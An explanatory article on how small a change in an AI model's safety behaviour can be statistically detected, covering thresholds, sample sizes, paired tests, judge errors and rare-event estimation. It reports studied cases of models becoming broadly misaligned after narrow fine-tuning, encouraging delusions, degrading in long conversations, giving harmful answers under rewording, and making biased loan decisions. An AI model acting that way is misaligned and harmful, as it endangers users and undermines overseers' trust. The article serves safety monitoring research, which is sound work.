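# How small a change in an AI model's behaviour can be detected before a safety breach

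## What does it mean for a change in behaviour to be detectable?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write answers to prompts. Before releasing one, a developer tests how often it does things it should not do, such as helping with a crime or deceiving a user, and accepts or rejects it based on the results. The version that passes is the baseline model. If a later version shows one of the tested behaviours more often, or more strongly, the behaviour has drifted. Every test for drift uses a limited number of answers, which vary by chance, so a small drift is hard to distinguish from chance. A test's minimum detectable drift is the smallest drift it detects with a stated probability, at a stated rate of false alarms. Whether that is small enough depends on how far the model can drift before a safety breach. A breach occurs when a measured behaviour passes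 a level that someone declared unacceptable in advance, or when the model commits an actual harmful act.

This subject is sometimes called "minimum detectable behavioural deformation", but the phrase has no settled use. "Minimum detectable drift" appears in the literature, for instance in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses it to state the precision of a set of test questions. People who design evaluations more often use "minimum detectable effect", which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. Analytical chemists, who faced the same problem decades earlier, use "detection limit" or "limit of detection". "Sensitivity" is also common but ambiguous. Currie (1995) points out in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including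 Detection and Quantification Capabilities* that chemists use it for the slope relating an instrument's response to the amount of a substance, while clinicians use it for the share of affected patients who test positive.

### Why an accepted model changes

The most studied cause of changes in a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to customer service, legal research or medical triage. Fine-tuning alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine every answer, so training for one task can change answers on any other.

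Emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, is the clearest case. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found it in eight further domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 user questions with correct and incorrect answers. Only training on the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned only on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

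The size of the effect varies widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on prompts outside those domains. Kaplan cites work by Dickson in which nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code reached only 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. A few dozen answers are enough to detect a rise to 30%, whereas Dickson's rise amounts to about six extra misaligned answers in a thousand.

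Providers update models without changing their names, so a model can also change without its users doing anything. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. For behaviour closer to safety, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how far chatbots encourage delusional or conspiratorial thinking over 20-turn conversations. The same ChatGPT-5 endpoint (the address at which software queries the model) gave opposite results when tested two months apart.

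A model's behaviour can change with its settings even when its parameters stay fixed. Some models can reason in writing before they answer, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan fine-tuned one such model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

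The remaining way a model's behaviour can change is through long use. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". In May 2026 OpenAI reported that, by its own figures, safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A test made of single questions would not detect this drift, because it develops only as the conversation grows.

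### Behaviour as a distribution of scores

To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator needs a precise definition of behaviour. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a distribution of scores. The model *M* writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x* drawn at random from some population of prompts. A scoring function *B* then gives the pair a number *B(x, y)* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the answer shows the behaviour in question, such as toxicity. The scores over many prompts form the distribution, and drift is the distance between the baseline model's distribution and the current model's. The evaluator may also choose a tolerance, which is the amount of true drift to accept without an alarm. With a tolerance of zero, any change counts.

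When each answer is scored 1 for complying with a harmful request and 0 for refusing, the compliance rate describes the whole distribution of scores. But when scores are graded, two models can have the same average toxicity even though one is mildly rude throughout and the other is polite except for a few vicious answers. A test that looks only at averages will miss this difference.

Under this definition, drift also depends on the prompts and on everything about how the model is run. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the software interface as in the chat window that ordinary users see. An evaluator who measured the baseline through one and the current version through the other would record a large drift even if the model had not changed.

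The scores usually come from a judge, a second model that reads the answers and rates them, so what counts as misaligned depends partly on the judge's instructions and cut-offs. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, used a common method in which a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and an answer is misaligned if it scores above 50 on coherence and below 30 on alignment. By that rule, a model fine-tuned only on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent cases, or 5.9%. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley's group did, so even rates for the same phenomenon are not directly comparable across papers. Comparing two versions of a model under one judge is safer because, Kaplan argues, the judge's constant biases cancel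 out unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

Chance enters mainly through the model itself. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a set of weighted candidates. At a sampling temperature of 0 it should always choose the most likely candidate, and higher temperatures give the others more chance. In practice, answers can vary even at 0. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), a small study of two models, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times. At temperature 0 the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other. At 0.7 almost every run produced a new answer. These figures count differences in wording, and a reworded refusal is still a refusal, so behaviour scores vary less, but they do still vary. According to Kaplan, Chen and colleagues found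 that when the same version of a model was asked again, its second answer disagreed with its first in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for the other.

### Noise floor, threshold, detectable drift and breach level

Four quantities now need separating, because reports on drift often give one of them where the reader needs another.

The noise floor is the spread of readings from repeated measurements of an unchanged model. Kaplan had 40 model configurations answer the same questions twice. On questions about seeking unneeded resources or influence, the two readings of one model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Nicholson calls such variation "baseline behavioural drift", but the word "drift" may confuse readers because the model has not changed.

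The alarm threshold is the measured difference at which the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, which are alarms on an unchanged model. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change in the model that the detector catches with a stated probability, called its power. No one observes that true change directly. The breach level comes from a judgement about harm, not from any property of the test.

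*Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the agency's predecessor, applied eight common ways of calculating a "detection limit" to the same task in 1968, counting a weak radioactive source for ten minutes. The answers differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. Some authors had been using a single term for different quantities. Currie distinguished the critical level, or decision limit, which is used to judge a result already obtained, from the detection limit, which describes what the method can find and is used in planning.

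The arithmetic is short. Suppose nothing is there to detect, and readings scatter around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only 5% of them exceed 1.645σ, so a decision limit of 1.645σ gives a false alarm rate of 5%. Now suppose that a true signal of exactly 1.645σ is present. Readings scatter around that value instead, half above and half below, and the half that falls below raises no alarm. The method therefore misses a signal as large as its own threshold every second time. To bring misses down to 5% as well, the true signal has to stand another 1.645σ above the threshold, which puts the detection limit at 3.29σ. (This assumes that the scatter stays the same as the signal grows.)

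Using one number as both the threshold and the detection limit is an old mistake. Currie describes an older rule in spectroscopy that came to use three standard deviations for both. The rule had a false alarm rate of only 0.15%, but it missed half of the signals at the stated limit. He also warns against reading "not detected" as proof of absence, and recommends that laboratories always report the estimate and its uncertainty rather than a zero. Likewise, a safety test that raises no alarm does not prove that the model's behaviour is unchanged, and its report should include the estimated change and its uncertainty.

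Studies of AI models usually use 80% power rather than Currie's 95%, which shortens the second step from 1.645 to 0.84 standard deviations. With a one-sided 5% threshold, the minimum detectable drift is then about 2.5 standard errors (a standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate). Kaplan uses a two-sided test, which checks for drift in either direction, and gets 2.8. A stated limit therefore means little without its error rates, because the same data can give a limit of 2.5, 2.8 or 3.29 standard errors.

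Chemistry also has a counterpart to the breach level. Currie calls it the requisite limit and illustrates it with a hypothetical network that monitors radon gas as a forerunner of earthquakes. The loss that society will accept determines the smallest earthquake the network must detect, and that earthquake corresponds to some level of radon. The instrument's detection limit has to be at or below that level, so an instrument that is excellent by laboratory standards can still fail the requirement.

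### An example with 400 prompts

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests. An evaluator gives 400 such requests to the baseline version and, some weeks later, 400 to the current one. If nothing has changed, each run yields about 20 compliances. The standard error of the compliance rate in one run is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 1.09 percentage points. Because the errors in the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is √2 times as large, about 1.5 points.

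If we accept a false alarm rate of 5% and look only for increases, the threshold is 1.645 times that, or about 2.5 points. The second run must contain about ten more compliances than the first to raise an alarm. This detector catches a true rise of about 3.8 points, from 5% to 8.8%, 80% of the time. If the scatter stays constant, the chances of an alarm are as follows.

| True compliance rate now | True drift (points) | Chance of an alarm |
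|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 6% | 1 | 16% |
| 7% | 2 | 36% |
| 7.5% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 8.8% | 3.8 | 80% |
| 10% | 5 | 95% |

A compliance rate of 10% varies more from run to run than one of 5%, so the scatter is not quite constant. With this included, the minimum detectable drift is about 4 points, and the chance of an alarm when the rate is 10% falls to about 91%.

If the breach level is 10%, the detector is only just adequate. It will probably raise an alarm on a model that has reached 9%, so a slow drift may be caught before the breach if someone tests the model while it is between 9% and 10%. If a single update takes the model from 5% to 12%, the detector can't raise an alarm until the next test, after the breach has happened.

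If the breach level is 7%, the detector fails. A model exactly at that level has drifted by 2 points, which is less than the threshold, so it passes the test almost two times in three. Lowering the threshold would catch more breaches but also cause more false alarms. To catch a 2-point drift 80% of the time with these two runs, the evaluator would have to flag any difference of 0.7 points or more, and would then flag an unchanged model about one time in three.

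Reducing noise is the better remedy. Some of the noise comes from the baseline, because its 5% is an estimate from 400 answers. NIST reproduces Currie's factors, which set the two limits at 2.33 and 4.65 times the standard deviation of a single background reading when the background is as uncertain as the sample, but at only 1.64 and 3.29 times when the background is well known. By the same reasoning, measuring the baseline model with many thousands of prompts before release would cut the threshold in this example to 1.8 points and the minimum detectable drift to 2.7. That minimum still exceeds 2 points, so the later run would also need more than 400 prompts.

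## How small a change can a fixed set of test prompts reveal?

The example with 400 prompts follows a general formula, which tells an evaluator before a test what the test will be able to detect. Let SE be the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates. The alarm threshold is z₁ × SE, and a true drift δ has to exceed it by another z₂ × SE to raise an alarm with the chosen power. The minimum detectable drift is therefore:

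δ = (z₁ + z₂) × SE

For a 5% false alarm rate, z₁ is 1.645 in a one-sided test and 1.96 in a two-sided one. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90% power.

The same formula gives the number of prompts. Suppose each version answers its own n prompts, and the true rate of bad answers is p₁ for the baseline and p₂ for the current version. A single yes-or-no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), so SE² = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. Solving for n gives:

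n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with a two-sided test and 80% power takes 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per version. Because the formula divides by δ², the number of prompts needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller. A rise from 5% to 7.5% needs about 1,470 prompts per version.

The number of prompts needed also depends on how well the evaluator knows the baseline. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning and counted how many more verdicts flipped than when a judge was given the same text twice. For a judge whose verdict flips 5% of the time on identical text, they calculate that detecting an excess of 5 percentage points takes about 185 cases,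 and an excess of 3 points about 477. The first figure is less than half of 430 because the calculation treats the 5% as exact, which leaves only one rate to estimate. Only one of their judges was tested on more than 477 cases. With 200 cases, the number used for most of the others, a test would miss a 3-point excess about half the time.

Calculating the limit also shows how large an effect could go undetected, which matters because Currie warned against reading "not detected" as proof of absence. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested whether rewriting an AI assistant's stored notes more explicitly would make different models interpret them alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, factual agreement rose by 0.009, which was well within chance. But with 172 notes, the smallest rise the study could reliably detect was about 0.033, so it could not distinguish a small benefit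 from none. They estimate that doing so would have required 10 to 15 times as many notes.

### Asking both versions the same questions

Some prompts provoke bad answers more readily than others. If each version answers a separate random set, one may get the harder set by luck, and this adds to the noise. Giving both versions the same prompts removes that part of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits what remains into three terms:

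SE² = (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / n

Here A and B are the two models, n is the number of questions, and K is the number of answers each model gives to each question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, on average. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. It is zero if B is worse than A by the same margin on every question, and larger if B is much worse on a few questions and identical on the rest.

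Pairing is especially useful for detecting drift because two versions of one model usually agree on most prompts. Suppose the compliance rate rises from 5% to 10% because 6% of prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 1% switch the other way. The variance of the difference on one prompt is then 0.07 − 0.05², or 0.0675, compared with 0.1375 for separate prompts. Pairing therefore cuts the number of prompts needed from about 430 to about 210.

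Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used paired tests to find hidden biases in models that screen job, loan and university applications. They gave a model two copies of an application that differed in one attribute, such as gender, and counted how often the decision flipped. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two versions of a model. If the decision flips in 20% of pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 8.9 percentage points with 200 pairs and 3.1 with 1,600. If it flips in only 5%, both figures halve.

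One of their results shows how much pairing can improve precision. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, assessed 1,490 loan applications, and its approval rate was 6 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. They report a confidence interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points, calculated with a method for independent groups, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Their paired test on the same decisions found that chance alone would produce such a result about three times in ten trillion, which corresponds to a standard error near 0.8 points. Ignoring the pairing would therefore lose about as much precision as discarding three-quarters of the applications.

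Testing many behaviours at once further raises the smallest change that can be detected. An evaluator who tracks 50 behaviours on an unchanged model, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect two or three false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 50, so each test has a 0.1% false alarm rate. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that this raises the minimum detectable effect with 200 pairs from 8.9 to 13.1 points. Repeating one test every week creates a similar problem.

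### Sampling several answers per question

Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the σ² terms by K. In Miller's worked example, 198 questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, σ² is 1/6 for each model and ω² is 1/9. Taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. However, ω² should be 1/12, because Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. With that value, the minimum detectable effect still falls, from about 12.9% to 6.8%.

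Repeating questions does not reduce ω², so in the corrected example even an unlimited number of answers per question would only lower the minimum to 5.7%. By the same formula, for a fixed total number of answers, one answer to each of many questions gives noise at least as low as many answers to each of a few. Repeated sampling is therefore useful when good prompts are scarce or hard to write.

Drift tests have an advantage here. If the model has not changed, every question has the same true rate before and after, so ω² is zero. An evaluator with enough computing time can therefore make the alarm threshold as low as desired by repeating a fixed set of prompts. However, repetition cannot reveal drift on requests outside that set.

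When a model answers with a single word, the evaluator can sometimes avoid sampling by reading the probability that the model assigns to that word. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make answers less variable. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions. In a second example, the change in temperature moves the average score from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same. The problem is worse for safety tests, because a model that complies with a request 2% of the time will usually refuse it every time at temperature 0, and may still do so after the true rate has reached 20%.

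### Paraphrases are not independent prompts

Evaluators can easily enlarge a test by rewording each request several times. But a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others too, so six wordings of one request provide less information than six different requests. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their scores. For example, 30 requests with six wordings each make 180 prompts. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 180 prompts provide about as much information as 51 independent ones.

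An evaluator who ignores the correlation will calculate a standard error that is too small. The true one is √3.5, or about 1.9, times as large, so the true minimum detectable drift is nearly twice the stated one. A threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate will instead give a rate of about 30%.

The correlation must be estimated from data because it differs greatly between tests. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how scores within each group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only about 10%. Weng and colleagues use bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. They resample whole cases, each with all its rewordings, because resampling the rewordings individually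 would make the intervals too narrow. When both versions answer the same prompts, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the changes in score, which may be lower or higher than the correlation between the scores themselves.

Rewording is still worth doing, because a single wording can be a poor guide to how a model responds to a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewordings deceptive. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4, they estimated that chance at below one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and at 19% for one of its rewordings. A test with one wording per request could easily miss a drift that appears only with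 other wordings.

### Why rare behaviours are hard

Serious failures tend to be rare in models that have passed their safety tests, and the rarer a failure is, the more prompts it takes to detect a doubling of its rate. The table shows how many are needed, using the formula for separate prompts with a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power.

| Rate before | Rate after | Prompts per version | Expected failures, before and after |
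|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

As the last column shows, an evaluator needs to see roughly 70 failures across the two runs to recognise a doubling, so rarer failures require more prompts. Larger relative changes are easier to detect. Dickson measured a rise from 0.07% to 0.68% after fine-tuning on insecure code. About 1,600 prompts per version would usually reveal this almost tenfold increase.

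Tests often find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 400 clean answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75%. If the baseline and the current version both give 400 clean answers, the rate may still have risen from almost nothing to 0.7%. The rule assumes independent prompts, which the 180 paraphrases above are not, so their bound is near 6% rather than 1.7%.

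Rates far below these bounds can still matter in a widely used product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need three million answers without the behaviour to rule out that rate.

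There is direct evidence that models that appear safe still fail at low rates. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures depend heavily on the judge that labels answers as harmful. Even if a model never failed, a judge that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag, on average, one answer per request.

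### How judge errors shrink the measured drift

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, in the clinical sense, is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will report a rate of:

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

The first term is a constant bias, so it cancels when the same judge scores both versions, as Kaplan argues. The factor in front of p remains and shrinks the measured drift. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.85, so a true drift of 5 points appears as 4.25 points.

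The shrinkage alone would multiply the number of prompts needed by 1/0.85², or about 1.4. False positives also add noise, which matters far more than the shrinkage when the behaviour is rare.

| Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Prompts per version, 5% to 10% | Prompts per version, 0.1% to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 430 | 23,500 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 490 | 45,500 |
| 90% | 99% | 560 | 222,000 |
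| 90% | 95% | 870 | 1,060,000 |

A judge with 95% specificity is tolerable for a common behaviour but close to useless for a rare one. If 0.1% of 100,000 answers are bad, it flags about 5,000 acceptable answers along with 90 of the 100 bad ones. To correct this, people or a more careful judge can reread the flagged answers, which are only about 5% of the total.

All this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both versions. If the current version writes in a different style, and this lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 94%, the measured failure rate rises by about one percentage point even with no drift. Editing the judge's instructions between runs carries a similar risk. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

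### Estimating rare behaviours from fewer answers

Since 2025 several groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for dozens of them to occur. One approach is to extrapolate from milder cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt which has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability *p* of doing so. They estimate *p* for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line. Evaluators can extend the line to forecast how high *p* would be for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set than they tested.

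They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population, and that ten scores are enough to determine the slope of the line. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. Because the forecasts are often several times too high or too low, they might reveal a hundredfold drift but would not reliably reveal a doubling.

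Targeted sampling makes the rare behaviour common, then corrects for this in the estimate. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate, provided that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

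The method of Angell and colleagues requires a reliable judge. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure, so the smallest estimates have little direct support. Liu and colleagues got weaker results when they tested the method independently on a Llama model. For requests about illegal goods, the method gave a failure rate of 0.57% with a budget of 1,024 answers, while 10,000 ordinary answers gave 0.25%.

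Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy some that look likely to turn harmful and drop some that don't, adjusting the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. Poor choices about which answers to copy make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. On one story prompt, where toxic endings occurred about 1.2 times in 100,000, the best variant was as precise as ordinary sampling with about twice as many answers, while a variant guided only by the judge's score did worse than ordinary sampling. Even with the best variant, estimates from repeated runs of 14,336 answers had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is more than the rate itself, so one such run on each version of a model could not reveal a doubling of the rate.

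This approach has an advantage when evaluators revise what counts as harmful. After Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, they could reuse their samples with errors of a few percent in most cases. Two methods that had targeted the old definition when sampling, including the one from Angell and colleagues, underestimated the new rate by about 60%. A model that drifts may likewise begin to fail in ways the original target did not cover.

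For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often very small models would choose one particular word or word fragment. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best estimator depended on whether the scoring penalised underestimates more than overestimates. In a drift test, estimates of zero for both versions would make the model look stable even if the true rate had changed. When ordinary sampling finds no events, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate, but a failed search gives no such bound.

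## Where should the alarm threshold be set, given false alarms and missed changes?

The threshold in the example with 400 prompts depends on a false alarm rate of 5%, which is only a convention, and on the assumption that readings follow a bell curve. Evaluators can drop the assumption if they measure how an unchanged model's readings vary. The false alarm rate is harder to settle, because it depends on how serious false alarms and missed changes are.

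### Calibrating on an unchanged model

Evaluators usually start by running the whole test repeatedly on the baseline model. They compare each run with the stored baseline results, exactly as they would compare a later version, and record a drift score. The distribution of these scores, called the null distribution, shows the noise floor. Evaluators then choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the null distribution exceeds.

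With a limited number of runs, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing a threshold from the recorded scores. Conformal calibration sorts the K null scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score with rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the false-alarm budget and the brackets mean rounding up. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026) applies this rule to recordings of sober rides. With 99 null scores and a 5% budget, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the model is still unchanged, its next score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of them are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, but the new score must come from the same process as the old ones. With fewer than 19 null scores, the required rank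 is higher than K, so no recorded score can serve as a threshold that guarantees 5%.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of null scores that the evaluator might have drawn. For any one set of 99 scores, the threshold's actual false alarm rate usually lies between 1.7% and 10%. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a study of hidden marks in AI output, reports false alarm rates from 2.4% to 8.6% for a nominal 5% threshold across 20 random splits of the same data.

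A stricter standard requires 95% confidence that the true rate of false alarms is at most 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that this takes at least 59 independent null scores. The highest of m scores falls below the true 95th percentile with probability 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. With 99 scores, the stricter standard moves the threshold from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest. One of Gao's own tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case because, like paraphrases of a prompt, they are not independent.

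### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

Running a full test 59 or 99 times is expensive. Evaluators can avoid this by using permutation tests or the bootstrap to build a null distribution from answers they already have.

A permutation test shuffles the labels that show which version gave which answer. Suppose both versions answer the same 400 prompts, and 24 prompts switch from refusal to compliance while 4 switch the other way. If the model had not changed, each of these 28 switches would be equally likely to go in either direction. The evaluator can therefore choose the direction of each switch at random, recalculate the difference, and repeat thousands of times. In this simple case, the evaluator can also calculate exactly that an alarm at 5% requires at least 19 of the 28 switches to be towards compliance, and that chance alone would produce 24 or more about once in 11,000 tests.

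The same idea works for more complicated drift scores. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it in *AgentProv* to check whether a company selling access to a model is really running the model it advertises. They send a trusted copy and the suspect service 20 kinds of request, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and record which tool each one picks in 50 attempts per kind. The drift score adds up the squared differences between the two sets of choices. To set the threshold, they pool the 100 choices for each kind of request, shuffle them into two new groups of 50 and recalculate the score. They repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the shuffles exceed.

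This test flagged all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons between a model and itself. A 5% false alarm rate would produce about two false alarms in those 36 comparisons. Comparing a model with itself is similar to the null test in Kaplan's study of disposition drift.

A harder check added system prompts, which are standing instructions that a provider places before the user's request. Two earlier tests based on the wording of answers then wrongly flagged an honest provider in 67% and 53% of cases, compared with 7% for the test based on tool choices. The earlier tests had detected a real change in wording caused by the added instructions, but the auditors were not looking for that change. Null runs should therefore include every variation that the evaluator is prepared to accept. If a new system prompt could make the model's behaviour worse, the evaluator should leave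 it out of the null runs and treat it as a change to detect.

The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can look. If b of w shuffles score at least as high as the real comparison, the p-value, which is the probability of so high a score by chance, is (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. The 1 is added because the real arrangement is one of the possible shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that much published software omits this 1 and can report a p-value of zero.

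*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which uses permutation tests to compare the internal representations of different models, found that thresholds settle after about 50 shuffles and recommends at least 200. Two hundred shuffles are enough to test one behaviour at a 5% level. But an evaluator who tracks 50 behaviours and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.1% or less for an alarm, and the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is about 0.5%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 1,000 shuffles.

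The bootstrap needs only the baseline model's answers. The evaluator draws two random samples with replacement from the stored answers and calculates the drift score between them. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution, provided the samples are the same sizes as those in the real comparison.

### What happens when the sample sizes differ

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how badly calibration can fail without that condition. It proposes a drift monitor for AI agents in banks, which converts an agent's written reasoning into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The monitor compares the average of 500 embeddings from the accepted version with the average of the latest 100 from live use. A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 baseline embeddings repeatedly into two halves and measure the distance between the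 halves. With a threshold set this way to give 5% false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm about 90% of the time for an unchanged agent.

The cause is a difference in noise. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. This is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012, or 50% higher, for samples of 500 and 100. For a single measurement such as a compliance rate, that increase would raise the false alarm rate only from 5% to about 9%. But the drift score combines the chance differences in all 128 dimensions of the embeddings, so the total varies little from one run to the next, and a 50% increase lifts nearly every reading above the threshold.

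The matched bootstrap avoids a mismatch in noise between calibration and live use by drawing samples of 500 and 100, the same sizes as in live use. With it, all ten unchanged agents stayed below the threshold, and all seven drifted agents exceeded it by a factor of at least 3.3. A mismatch can also hide drift by setting the threshold too high. For low-risk agents with only 50 baseline samples, the half-split method set one threshold at 0.126, compared with a matched value of about 0.052, and a drifted agent received only a mild warning.

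The agents in this study were simulated as random vectors. The 90% figure follows from the arithmetic and should apply to real agents with similar statistics, but because the simulated drift was large, the study provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect small drifts.

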